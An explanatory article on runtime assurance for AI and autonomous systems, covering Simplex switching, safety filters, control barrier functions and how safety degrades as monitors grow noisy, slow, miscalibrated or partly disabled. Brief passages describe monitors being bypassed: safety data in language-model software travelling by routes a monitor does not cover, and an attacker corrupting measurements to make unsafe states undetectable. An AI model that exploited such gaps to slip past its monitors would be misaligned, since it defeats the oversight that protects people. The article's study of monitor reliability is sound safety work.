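# How AI systems fail when their runtime monitors degrade: gradual and abrupt failure

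## What a runtime monitor does and how it can fail gradually or abruptly

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and can raise an alarm, block an action or trigger a fallback. The fallback is what the system does when its normal controller is not allowed to continue, such as stopping or asking a person. Aircraft, robots, automated cars and software agents built on language models use such monitors. In an AI system, the monitor usually checks a policy, the learned component that proposes actions. Learned policies are often too complex to verify in advance, so designers run an untrusted policy under a simpler monitor that can replace its actions with safer ones, a design called runtime assurance.

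Monitors also fail, often only partially. For example, dirt can build up on a camera, or a software update can reroute the data that an alarm depends on. The monitor keeps running, but it is noisier, slower, worse calibrated or less complete than its design assumes. The resulting loss of safety can be small or nearly total, and the size of the fault alone does not determine which.

### The loop, and one decision inside it

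Sensors measure the state of the system and its surroundings. The policy uses these measurements to propose an action. The monitor uses the measurements, and usually the proposed action, to test whether the system could still stay safe afterwards. A switch then either passes on the proposed action or substitutes the fallback's action. The machine carries out the chosen action and the cycle repeats, often many times a second.

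Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the monitor and switch as a single function that takes a state and a desired input and returns an actual input. The function must first keep the state within the safety constraints and, subject to that, keep the actual input as close as possible to the desired one. It does not depend on how the policy works internally, so a more complex policy does not make the safety proof harder, and a retrained policy does not require a new proof.

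In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for a recovery. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and completed the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS monitors the actions of a pilot rather than a learned policy. It projects the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up from its current state, then compares that path with a stored terrain profile plus a buffer. While the path clears the buffered terrain, the system leaves the controls alone. When the path meets it, the system flies the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear.

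Auto GCAS tests whether a recovery would still work if it began now, not whether anything has already gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has broken no rule because it has not hit the wall, but no available control can prevent the crash. They call the set of all states that break no rule the constraint set. The safe set is the smaller set of states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. A monitor has to intervene at the edge of the safe set. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle at speed v with braking deceleration a, that edge is the stopping distance, v²/(2a).

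A delivery vehicle that travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. Its policy sets speed and steering, and its monitor triggers braking for pedestrians.

### Switching to a backup or correcting the action

The Simplex architecture, the older of the two main designs, switches from the untrusted controller to a trusted backup. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with an engineer who has a slow sorting program that she can verify and a fast one that she cannot. She lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or modify items, checks in a single pass that the output is in order, and sets a timer. If the fast program runs out of time or fails the check, the slow one sorts the list, so the answer is correct whatever the fast program does.

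Physical control rarely allows such a check, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex uses a weaker check, which allows any command that would leave the system in a state the simple controller can still handle and rejects the rest. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller derived from the much older 747.

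*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the design to testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating the control software of running ones, and applies it to deep-learning controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the same loop as its operational foundation. The switch also has to work in the other direction. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the handover logic between redundant systems has its own failure modes, which research on algorithms tends to neglect.

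A safety filter changes the proposed action, usually as little as possible, instead of discarding it. In the common form that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the action the policy proposes and u is the action the machine will carry out. h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, and ḣ is the rate at which h changes under u. α increases with h and is zero at the edge. Deep inside the safe set h is large, so the constraint lets h fall quickly and most actions pass unchanged. Near the edge the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at the edge h may not fall at all. The choice of α determines whether corrections start early and gently or late and sharply.

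A plain switch can chatter, flipping repeatedly between policy and backup when the policy keeps moving the system towards the boundary, which wears out actuators. A filter gives smoother motion but generally needs more computation. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use the term "safety filter" more broadly, for both designs, because each has a fallback policy, a monitor and a rule for intervening. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the same three parts to an AI assistant in dialogue, where the monitor predicts risk using a deliberately pessimistic model of how the person might respond.

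A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute in advance from a formal safety rule and a model of the system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rule in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, such as a rule that a valve, once open, must not close again within three seconds. They treat operation as a game in which the environment moves, the system replies, and the system loses if it ever breaks the rule. Solving the game identifies every state from which the system can avoid losing, whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or correct unsafe actions after the policy chooses them. Either way, it has to plan ahead. For example, it must slow a car heading for a cliff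 long before any sensor could register a fall. The model can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do.

### What the safety guarantee assumes

According to Wang and colleagues, the filtered system is guaranteed to stay safe if it starts inside the set that the fallback can maintain, and if the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor's check when the fallback action passes it. This holds for any policy, however bad, so safety depends entirely on the rest of the loop. The monitor must be working, have accurate information about the system's state and how the system moves, and return its result before the action takes effect.

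Alwyn Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argues that runtime verification can protect a system only if people can trust the verification itself. Hobbs and colleagues put this worry as "who checks the checker?" and write that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) similarly notes that precomputed switching rules, which need little computation, have guarantees that depend on the accuracy of mathematical certificates. Sha's list of properties to verify includes timeliness and protection of the simple component from faults in the complex one.

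Once an assumption fails, even slightly, the proof no longer guarantees anything. Software can generate controllers from rules of the form "if the environment behaves like this, the system will behave like that". *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) shows that when the environment doesn't behave as assumed, such a controller can silently lose most of the behaviour the rules guaranteed.

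Losing a proof does not always lead to an accident, though, because real systems often have slack. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) measures that slack for a road vehicle obeying a formal safe-driving rule. In the configuration labeled "safer", the monitor can misjudge the risk for two cycles before the vehicle breaks the rule. In the "safe" configuration it can be wrong for one cycle, and in the "unsafe" configuration it must be right every time. Whether a faulty distance sensor is dangerous therefore depends on where the vehicle is when the fault occurs.

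### Noise, delay, miscalibration and partial disablement

A monitor misses an alarm when it raises no alarm for a dangerous situation or action, and gives a false alarm when it intervenes in a safe one. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) defines a correct monitor as one that makes neither error. Four kinds of degradation make a monitor more prone to these errors.

Noise is random errors or gaps in what the monitor receives. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson and Logan, 2026) gives two examples from the field. Messages from the Mars Science Laboratory arrive out of order, and drones lose telemetry, which produces spurious readings and forces engineers to tune monitors by hand. Some noise is present from the start, so degradation adds to an error rate that is already above zero. In an aircraft-landing example in *Learning Robust Markov Models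 for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), the monitor receives only the perceived positions of vehicles on the ground, which may differ from their true positions, so even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk.

A delayed monitor may give the right verdict, but late. *Dual Stress* (2026), which evaluates a collision monitor for a simulated vehicle, delays every measurement by 50 or 100 milliseconds. A separate condition combines the 100-millisecond delay with noise and a 5% chance per step of losing a measurement. This is a sensible test because one overloaded or damaged component can cause all three. The monitor's own reasoning can also cause delay. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot policies that turn images and instructions into movement, notes that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it is meant to prevent. Checking too rarely has a similar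 effect. In the recoverability work, a monitor that samples at four times the basic interval can miss a rise in risk and call the backup controller too late.

A miscalibrated monitor has an alarm threshold or risk score that no longer matches the error rate its designers intended. *RESCUE* (2026) reports an example among monitors for robot policies. The researchers set a threshold for 5% false alarms on validation data, but the rate in evaluation averaged 26.5% over three training runs. The monitor's scores still ranked failures effectively, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

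Partial disablement means that some of the monitor's checks no longer run or no longer receive all the input they need. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) studies this in language-model software. It defines a runtime monitor as any component that observes the software framework's state and can affect a safety-relevant decision, for instance by blocking a request or interrupting a tool call. In the failures it describes, nothing crashes and the monitor remains in the configuration, but safety-relevant data travels by a route the monitor does not cover. None of its 18 cases documents a monitor working, then failing, then being repaired, so they are better evidence that such gaps exist than that working monitors develop them.

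The four kinds sometimes overlap. A measurement lost at random for one step behaves like noise, while the permanent loss of a camera disables part of the monitor.

### Graceful and abrupt failure

A degradation curve plots harm, or lost service, against the severity of a monitor fault. Severity might be measured as metres of position error, milliseconds of delay or the share of checks that have stopped working. Failure is gradual when a slightly worse fault causes only a small, predictable rise in harm, and abrupt when it causes a large rise. One system can fail both ways if its curve stays nearly flat over a wide range of severity and then climbs steeply.

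The vehicle with two cycles of slack has such a threshold. It can misjudge risk for two cycles without breaking the safe-driving rule, but one more cycle can break it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a more gradual relation. It bounds the probability of a missed alarm by the sum of a chosen error rate, a term that shrinks as calibration data accumulates, and the statistical distance between two probability distributions, which is zero when operation matches calibration. A slight mismatch therefore loosens the bound only slightly. The bound covers missed alarms, however, and harm increases gradually too only if each additional missed alarm does a similar amount of damage.

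The horizontal axis of the curve is severity, not time. A sensor can drift for months without an accident until the safety margin runs out and a little more drift causes a crash. That failure is gradual in time but abrupt in severity. Conversely, one of several overlapping sensors can fail instantly and raise the risk only a little. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, singles out gradual faults as especially difficult because the readings remain plausible while accuracy and safety margins erode. Slow drift does give maintenance staff time to act, provided that they measure the remaining margin instead of waiting for accidents to increase.

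Safety and availability, the share of time or tasks in which a system delivers its normal service, can also degrade differently. As a monitor becomes prone to false alarms, a machine that can safely stand still may injure nobody but complete almost no work, so its safety degrades gracefully while its availability collapses. A deliberate design choice can have the opposite effect, keeping the service but removing the protection. The requirements for Auto GCAS forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, so the pilot flies on as usual without the protection, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

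How many errors of each kind people will accept depends on how disruptive an interruption is. Hobbs and colleagues observe that lift doors can reopen needlessly with little harm, because there are almost always stairs, whereas a fighter aircraft on a mission has no such alternative. In that case, losing service can also reduce safety. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no ground collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

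## Measuring harm and lost service as a monitor gets worse

To draw a degradation curve, a tester chooses a monitor fault, a scale for its severity, a measure of harm and a measure of service, then runs the same scenarios at several severities. For comparison, the tester also runs them with a healthy monitor, to measure how much harm occurs when everything works as designed, and with no monitor, to see what the policy does unprotected. Results with a degraded monitor usually fall between these two, but they can also be worse than with no monitor.

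### Choosing the fault and the measures

In the first series of runs, the fault should affect only the monitor. If the tester blurs a camera that also feeds the policy, the policy may make more dangerous errors while the monitor catches fewer, and the tester cannot separate the two effects from the curve. A second series with the shared camera blurred is still worthwhile, because dirt on a real lens affects both the policy and the monitor.

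Intermittent faults are harder to rank by severity than a position error or a delay. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) uses two scales for control software that sometimes misses its deadline, and both also suit a monitor that sometimes skips a cycle. One limits how many deadlines the software may miss in any window of a given length, and the other limits how many it may miss in a row. Suppose a monitor on a vehicle moving at 10 m/s is meant to check ten times a second but misses three of every ten checks. The vehicle travels at most 2 m between checks if the misses are never consecutive, but 4 m if all three are.

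Xu and colleagues measure harm as the largest distance during a run between the system's actual path and the path it would have followed if it had met every deadline. They count the system as safe if that distance stays below a set limit. Unlike a crash count, this measure includes near misses, so it can show a shrinking safety margin before anyone gets hurt. When the component under test is a monitor, a run with the healthy monitor is a better reference than an uninterrupted drive, because a correct emergency stop also takes a vehicle off its ideal path.

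One missed deadline may matter far more during a manoeuvre that needs large, rapid corrections than in steady motion. A worst-case curve therefore has to cover every possible pattern of misses, and a run of 20 cycles has more than a million. Xu and colleagues compute an upper bound on the distance instead of trying every pattern. The true worst case is at or below this bound, so the system may still be safe at a severity where the bound exceeds the limit.

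Safety and availability can degrade differently, so the tester also needs a service curve, which might plot deliveries completed or the share of time a vehicle keeps moving. Without one, a monitor that warns on every input, the extreme case in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), would score best. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, say an evaluation should also check whether the monitor stays within the system's limits on execution time and hardware.

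### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, turn these comparisons into three numbers. They give each moment of a run a safety reward, which is very low if, say, a car hits a pedestrian, and a mission reward, which reflects progress on the task. Adding up the rewards from the next moment to the end of the run gives a safety return S and a mission return M. The three metrics are averages over the situations in which the system has to work:

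safety gain = average of [S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)]

residual hazard = average of [S(with perfect predictions) − S(with monitor)]

availability cost = average of [M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)]

The definitions apply to learned perception functions, such as pedestrian detectors. "Perfect predictions" means that the true answers replace the detector's output. For a policy that proposes actions, the equivalent would be a flawless policy. Nobody can average over every real situation, so Guerin and colleagues use labeled test data or a simulator. They warn that the results apply only to the model and conditions tested.

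Adding the first two definitions cancels the term for the monitored system and leaves the difference between perfect predictions and no monitor. This difference does not depend on the monitor, so if the policy and the scenarios stay the same, residual hazard rises by exactly as much as safety gain falls when the monitor degrades.

If a policy makes 1,000 dangerous errors, a monitor that catches 99% of them lets 10 through, and one that catches 98% lets 20 through. If each uncaught error counts as one unit of hazard, safety gain falls from 990 to 980, or about 1%, while residual hazard doubles. On a linear plot that includes the 1,000 errors of the unmonitored policy, the increase from 10 to 20 is barely visible. A logarithmic harm axis is more informative for a monitor that starts out good.

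Because lost service is measured separately from harm, someone still has to decide how much service to give up. Guerin and colleagues tested two simple monitors on an image classifier after changing the brightness of the test images. One had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304, and the other had 0.074 and 0.154. The first removes more than twice as much hazard but rejects about twice as many good predictions. Which is preferable depends on how harmful an error is compared with an interruption.

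Safety gain can also be negative. In the same work, a drone that no longer knows its position looks for a landing zone in a camera image, and a monitor rejects candidate zones that appear to contain roads or buildings. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. Rejecting a good zone can make the drone land somewhere worse, and the monitor sometimes made the outcome less safe than having no monitor. For a system like this, the harm curve should include faults that cause only false alarms.

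### Why detector accuracy does not predict accidents

Testing a monitor on labeled images is much easier than testing it in a moving vehicle, but the two tests can give very different results. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when its pedestrian detector finds someone in a critical region ahead. In the simulation, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The monitor checks for low image contrast and for inconsistent detections between frames, and if it finds either, the car brakes at once. The researchers injected twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels, most at several intensities, for 53 runs in total. They then scored the same monitor in two ways.

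| Scoring method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and lost driving time, over whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On individual images, the monitor catches about three-quarters of the detector's errors and rejects few correct outputs. But over whole runs, it prevents half of the accidents and reduces driving time by 80%.

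Most of the lost service occurs because any alarm stops the car, and in this simulation the car then stays stopped until the run ends. A single early alarm can therefore eliminate nearly all of the run's 220 steps of driving. The monitor raised an alarm on about a quarter of all images, made up of 18.7% where the detector had made an error and 6.5% where it had not. The image-by-image score counts an alarm about a real but harmless detector error as a success, even though that alarm loses as much driving time as a false one.

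The exact figures call for some caution. Without the monitor, 8 of the 53 runs (about 15%) led to an accident, so "half" means the monitor prevented 4 accidents. The simulated car also stops instantly, which overstates the monitor's safety, and never sets off again after an alarm, which overstates the lost service. The averages don't form a degradation curve because they mix different faults and intensities. A curve would need a separate result for each intensity of one fault.

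Another weakness of image scores is that they usually treat all errors alike. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a car that misses a crossing pedestrian with one that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, an error that might not change the car's behaviour. They also cite tests by Haq and colleagues in which simulation exposed safety violations that offline testing had not found.

Some popular metrics cannot detect certain monitor faults. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a bad input gets a higher rejection score than a good one. It does not depend on the alarm threshold, so it stays the same when the threshold is no longer set correctly. In *RESCUE*, for example, robot-policy monitors still ranked failures well while their false-alarm rate was far above target. Accuracy can be even more misleading, because a monitor that never raises an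 alarm is right 99% of the time if the policy errs dangerously in 1% of cases.

### The miss rate on demands

A correctly measured miss rate can still mislead if the tester measures it on the wrong occasions. The monitor protects people only on demands, which are the occasions when the policy errs dangerously, and policies err more often in some conditions than in others.

Suppose the policy makes 1,000 dangerous errors, 200 of them in fog, and the monitor misses 30% of the errors in fog and 1% of the rest. It then misses 60 errors in fog and 8 elsewhere. The total is 68, so the miss rate on demands is 6.8%.

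Now suppose that fog accounts for only 2% of driving time. A tester who weights the two miss rates by time gets 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.6%, and expects 16 errors to get through. The true figure is more than four times as high, although both of the tester's miss rates are correct. In general, the rate of uncaught errors over all driving is

(average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance of the two rates

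where the averages and the covariance run over driving conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. The covariance is positive when the policy errs more often in the conditions where the monitor misses more. In the example it contributes about 52 of the 68 uncaught errors. Two monitors that tend to fail from the same cause raise the same problem, since their joint miss rate exceeds the product of their separate ones.

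The breakdown by condition also shows which faults to worry about. A fault that doubles the miss rate in fog raises the total from 68 to 128, while one that doubles it everywhere else raises the total only to 76. A test on a sunny track would detect only the second fault.

To estimate the rate on demands, a tester needs examples of the policy's own dangerous errors, in roughly the proportions in which they occur in service. Staged errors can fill the gaps if the tester weights each condition by its share of the errors that occur in service. The estimate applies only to the version of the policy that was tested, because further training can shift the errors into conditions that the monitor covers less well.

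### Including false alarms and delay

A miss rate doesn't measure late or false alarms. Kaczmarek's *A Neuromorphic Safety Monitor for Verifiable Runtime Assurance in Stochastic Control Loops* (2026) combines misses, late alarms and false alarms in one risk calculation. According to Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), Kaczmarek models the monitor as a sensor with random errors, described by a measured miss rate, a false-alarm rate and a distribution of detection delays, and uses these to derive a probabilistic bound on the risk of failure over a finite period. Al-Eryani considers it the strongest existing form of the runtime-assurance guarantee for an imperfect monitor.

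A rough calculation shows why such a bound needs the whole distribution of delays and not just the average. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of dangerous errors, and 3% of its correct alarms come too late for the fallback to work. A late alarm is as bad as a missed error, so the monitor fails on 1% + 99% × 3%, or about 4%, of dangerous errors. Out of 1,000 such errors, about 40 get through instead of 10. The average delay could still be short, because only the slowest few alarms arrive too late.

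The length of the period matters because the risk accumulates. With a 4% chance of failure per demand, the chance of at least one failure in ten demands can be as high as 40%. Each false alarm also triggers the fallback unnecessarily, which adds whatever risk a stop carries.

In this kind of calculation, risk rises smoothly as the monitor's error rates get worse, which suggests graceful failure. Al-Eryani objects that the calculation assumes errors occur at some rate. An attacker who controls some of the monitor's measurements does not make errors at random. For a linear model of a mobile-phone network, Al-Eryani proves that safety can then depend on a sharp threshold. In one configuration with six cells and eight measurement channels, the monitor can tolerate one corrupted channel. If two are corrupted, an attacker can make a safe course of events and an unsafe one produce identical measurements,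 and the monitor cannot tell them apart however accurate it is or however much computing power it has.

The threshold applies to monitors that switch to the fallback only after the system has actually left a trigger region. A more cautious monitor can act on the worst state that fits the measurements. Without noise, this keeps the network safe even beyond the threshold, but it also lets the attacker force the fallback at will, causing a loss of service.

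### Telling a steep slope from a jump

Al-Eryani can derive that threshold mathematically. A tester with a real system usually has to look for one in measurements, and tests at two severities cannot reveal it. In a separate simulation, Al-Eryani adds genuine extra traffic to one cell. The system stays safe with up to 2 additional sessions per period and fails at 5. The monitor works correctly throughout, but the fallback lacks the capacity for the higher load. The limit could lie anywhere between 2 and 5, and the overload could build up gradually or set in all at once, because a straight line, a smooth curve and a vertical step would all fit these two results.

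Testing intermediate severities helps distinguish a steep rise in harm from a jump. The tester can repeatedly test the midpoint of whichever interval has the largest rise. If the curve is continuous, the rise across each interval shrinks towards zero as the intervals narrow, however steep the slope. If there is a jump, the interval containing it still shows almost the whole rise. Each severity needs enough runs, because when accidents are rare, chance alone can produce an apparent jump.

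To judge whether a failure is abrupt, a designer can compare the range of fault sizes over which harm rises steeply with how much the fault varies in service. If a monitor's delay varies by 20 milliseconds over a working day, and a 5-millisecond increase takes harm from negligible to severe, the failure is abrupt for the system's operators. No finite number of tests can prove that harm makes a discontinuous jump, but a designer rarely needs that proof.

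The choice of harm measure can make harm appear to jump as a monitor slows. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a delivery vehicle that is travelling at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop. The monitor can delay braking by up to 0.2 seconds without causing a collision. With a delay of 0.21 seconds the vehicle hits the pedestrian at 1 m/s, and with 0.3 seconds at about 3.2 m/s. The number of collisions jumps from zero to one as the delay passes 0.2 seconds, while the impact speed rises from zero very steeply but continuously. Both measures are correct, but impact speed better indicates how badly the pedestrian is likely to be hurt.

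Averaging has the opposite effect and can make abrupt failure look gradual. If pedestrians step out at distances spread evenly between 10 and 20 m, the share of runs that end in a collision rises linearly from zero with no delay to 100% with a one-second delay. Yet each run has a sharp threshold of delay above which the vehicle hits the pedestrian. A tester who kept only the averages would report that the vehicle fails gradually, but on a narrow street where everyone steps out at 12 m, it would fail abruptly.

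## Noisy measurements and safety margins

The delivery vehicle from the earlier examples needs 10 m to brake from 10 m/s. If it takes 0.5 seconds to react, it covers another 5 m before the brakes act, so it must start reacting when a pedestrian is at least 15 m away. Because distance sensors are noisy, the designers set the brakes to trigger at a measured distance of 17 m, which leaves a margin of 2 m.

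The margin is too small whenever the sensor overestimates the distance by more than 2 m. Suppose the error is Gaussian with mean zero and stays constant during each approach. The table gives the expected results of 1,000 approaches to a person who stays in the vehicle's path. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 3 m, the vehicle starts braking 1 m too late and hits the person at about 3.2 m/s.

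| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of braking too late | Collisions | Collisions above 3.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.003% | 0.03 | almost none |
| 1 m | 2.3% | 23 | 1 |
| 2 m | 16% | 159 | 67 |

The number of collisions rises smoothly but very unevenly with the noise. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 m multiplies collisions by about 700, and raising it from 1 to 2 m multiplies them by 7. If rain regularly raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 m, the vehicle's operators will experience an abrupt failure even though the underlying curve is smooth.

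The margin has to stay four standard deviations wide to keep the risk at 0.003%. It is 4 m when the standard deviation is 1 m and 8 m when it is 2 m. With the 8 m margin, the trigger moves out to 23 m, and the vehicle brakes for many people who would have left its path in time.

Errors that persist are worse than errors that change from one reading to the next, because extra readings don't help against a constant offset. Suppose the sensor takes readings at true distances of 17, 16 and 15 m, each with a fresh error, and any reading of 17 m or less triggers the brakes. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 m, the probability that all three readings exceed 17 m is 50% × 16% × 2.3%, or about 0.2%, compared with 2.3% for a persistent error.

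### Control barrier functions

A single trigger distance works for a vehicle that always travels at the same speed and either brakes fully or not at all. A safety filter corrects the action continuously, so its margin has to work at every speed and distance. The filter described in the first section allows an action only if ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0, where h is non-negative in safe states and negative elsewhere. Control theorists call h a control barrier function if every state has at least one action that meets this condition.

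For the delivery vehicle, ignoring reaction time, a suitable choice is the distance D to a stationary pedestrian minus the stopping distance:

h = D − v²/(2a)

If u is the acceleration, then ḣ = −v(1 + u/a), which is zero under full braking. Let α(h) be h multiplied by 1 per second. At a speed of 10 m/s, the condition limits the acceleration to at most 5(h/10 − 1) m/s². At a distance of 30 m, the policy may accelerate at up to 5 m/s². At 20 m it may no longer speed up, at 15 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 10 m it must brake fully.

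The distance D alone would not work as h. D shrinks at rate v, and braking cannot change v instantly, so near the pedestrian no action would meet the condition.

### Input-to-state safety

The guarantee assumes that the machine does exactly what the filter commands. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) gives a small example of what can happen when it doesn't. A quantity x changes at the rate −x + x²u and must not exceed 2. Setting the input u to zero is safe, because x then decays. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input while x is at 2, x grows without limit. The failure is abrupt because x still decays to zero when the disturbance is just below 0.5, but grows without limit when it is just above.

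A different controller, u = −x², prevents this abrupt failure. Under any disturbance of size at most d, x stays at or below 2 + d²/4, which is 2.25 for d = 1 and 2.0025 for d = 0.1.

Kolathaya and Ames call this property input-to-state safety. If the disturbance never exceeds δ, the system stays in a slightly larger set, in which

h(x) ≥ −γ(δ)

where γ is continuous, increases with δ and is zero when δ is zero. This is a formal version of graceful failure. If δ is the severity of a fault and γ(δ) is the worst shortfall in safety, the degradation curve starts at zero and has no jumps.

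A filter can obtain this property by tightening its condition to

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + b²/ε

where ḣ is the rate that the model predicts for the commanded action, b measures how strongly the input affects ḣ, and ε is a positive number that the designer chooses. The disturbance can reduce ḣ by at most bδ, and the new term adds b²/ε. Their combined effect, b²/ε − bδ, is lowest when b = εδ/2, where it equals −εδ²/4. If α(h) is a constant α_c times h, it follows that h never falls below −εδ²/(4α_c). Halving the disturbance reduces the worst shortfall to a quarter.

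A small shortfall in h can still hurt someone, because the delivery vehicle's impact speed, √(2a|h|), rises fastest as h first drops below zero. A designer who wants injuries to increase gradually too should build a buffer into h, so that the first small shortfalls use up empty road instead of causing a collision.

### A truck that responds late

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested the method on a full-size truck without a trailer. The truck follows another vehicle at 16 m/s, receives that vehicle's position, speed and acceleration by radio, and must respond when that vehicle brakes hard. To make the runs comparable, the researchers fed the truck the same recorded braking manoeuvre each time. Here h is the actual gap minus the required gap, which depends on both vehicles' speeds and is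 2 m at a standstill.

In simulation the ordinary filter kept h above zero, but on the real truck h repeatedly fell below zero. The engine and brakes responded late, so the actual acceleration differed from the commanded acceleration by up to about 4 m/s². The researchers treated this difference as a disturbance with a bound δ of 4.5 m/s² and added the tightening term.

A constant ε gives a poor trade-off between the safety guarantee and performance. With α_c = 0.1 per second and ε = 0.8, the formula guarantees only that h stays above −40.5 m, which is useless on a road. The truck stayed safe in the test, but it followed at about 50 m instead of the intended 25 m. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) shows the same trade-off in a two-variable example. Making ε ten times smaller cuts the guaranteed limit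 on the shortfall from 2.25 to 0.225, but it moves the system's resting point from 2 to 11, when the undisturbed controller would settle at 1.

To fix this, they let ε increase with h, so that the correction is strong near the edge of the safe set and weakens further inside. For the truck, they used ε = ε₀e^(λh), where λ = 0 makes ε constant. The table shows six of the nine settings, with three runs for each.

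| ε₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) | Guaranteed minimum of h | Lowest h measured | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |

Two of the settings each add about 4.7 m of following distance, but one guarantees −4.38 m and the other −202.5 m. Varying the correction therefore gives a much stronger guarantee for the same loss of service.

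Even a guaranteed minimum of −4.38 m does not rule out a collision, because the required gap at a standstill is only 2 m. In testing, the truck also violated the original safety requirement under the setting with the strongest guarantee. The evidence that the truck is safe in practice comes from a few runs of one braking manoeuvre. Under the theorem, a somewhat larger lag would worsen the guaranteed minimum only somewhat.

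### Allowing for errors in the estimated state

The truck's disturbance arose between the command and the wheels, but sensor noise enters earlier, because the filter evaluates h at an estimated state instead of the true one. Suppose the delivery vehicle knows its speed exactly but overestimates the distance by up to e metres. Its filter then enforces ḣ ≥ −α_c(h + e), so h can fall to −e but no lower. A 1 m error therefore reduces the safety margin by at most 1 m. Speed errors also matter, since a vehicle that measures 9.5 m/s when moving at 10 m/s underestimates its stopping distance by about 1 m.

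The obvious fix is to subtract the error bound e from the measured distance. A measurement-robust filter extends this to any bounded error in the state. Each term in the filter's condition has a maximum rate of change with respect to the state. Multiplying that rate by the error bound gives the term's largest possible error. The filter subtracts these amounts before it accepts an action. Part of the correction grows with the size of the action, because the action's effect is also uncertain. When the error bound is zero, the filter is the same as the ordinary one.

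Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested this on a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. The Segway drove forward at 1 m/s, estimated its position with a camera and had to stay within 2 m of its starting point. The error bound was 0.4 m. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed inside the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, which also checked that a backup controller could still keep the Segway safe, both positions stayed inside the limit.

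This filter needs to know the error bound in advance. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose one that does not. It tightens the condition by γ₁b + γ₂b², where b is again the influence of the input and the designer chooses the two positive coefficients. For a disturbance to the input of at most δ, and with α(h) = α_c h, the result is

h ≥ −(max(0, δ − γ₁))²/(4γ₂α_c)

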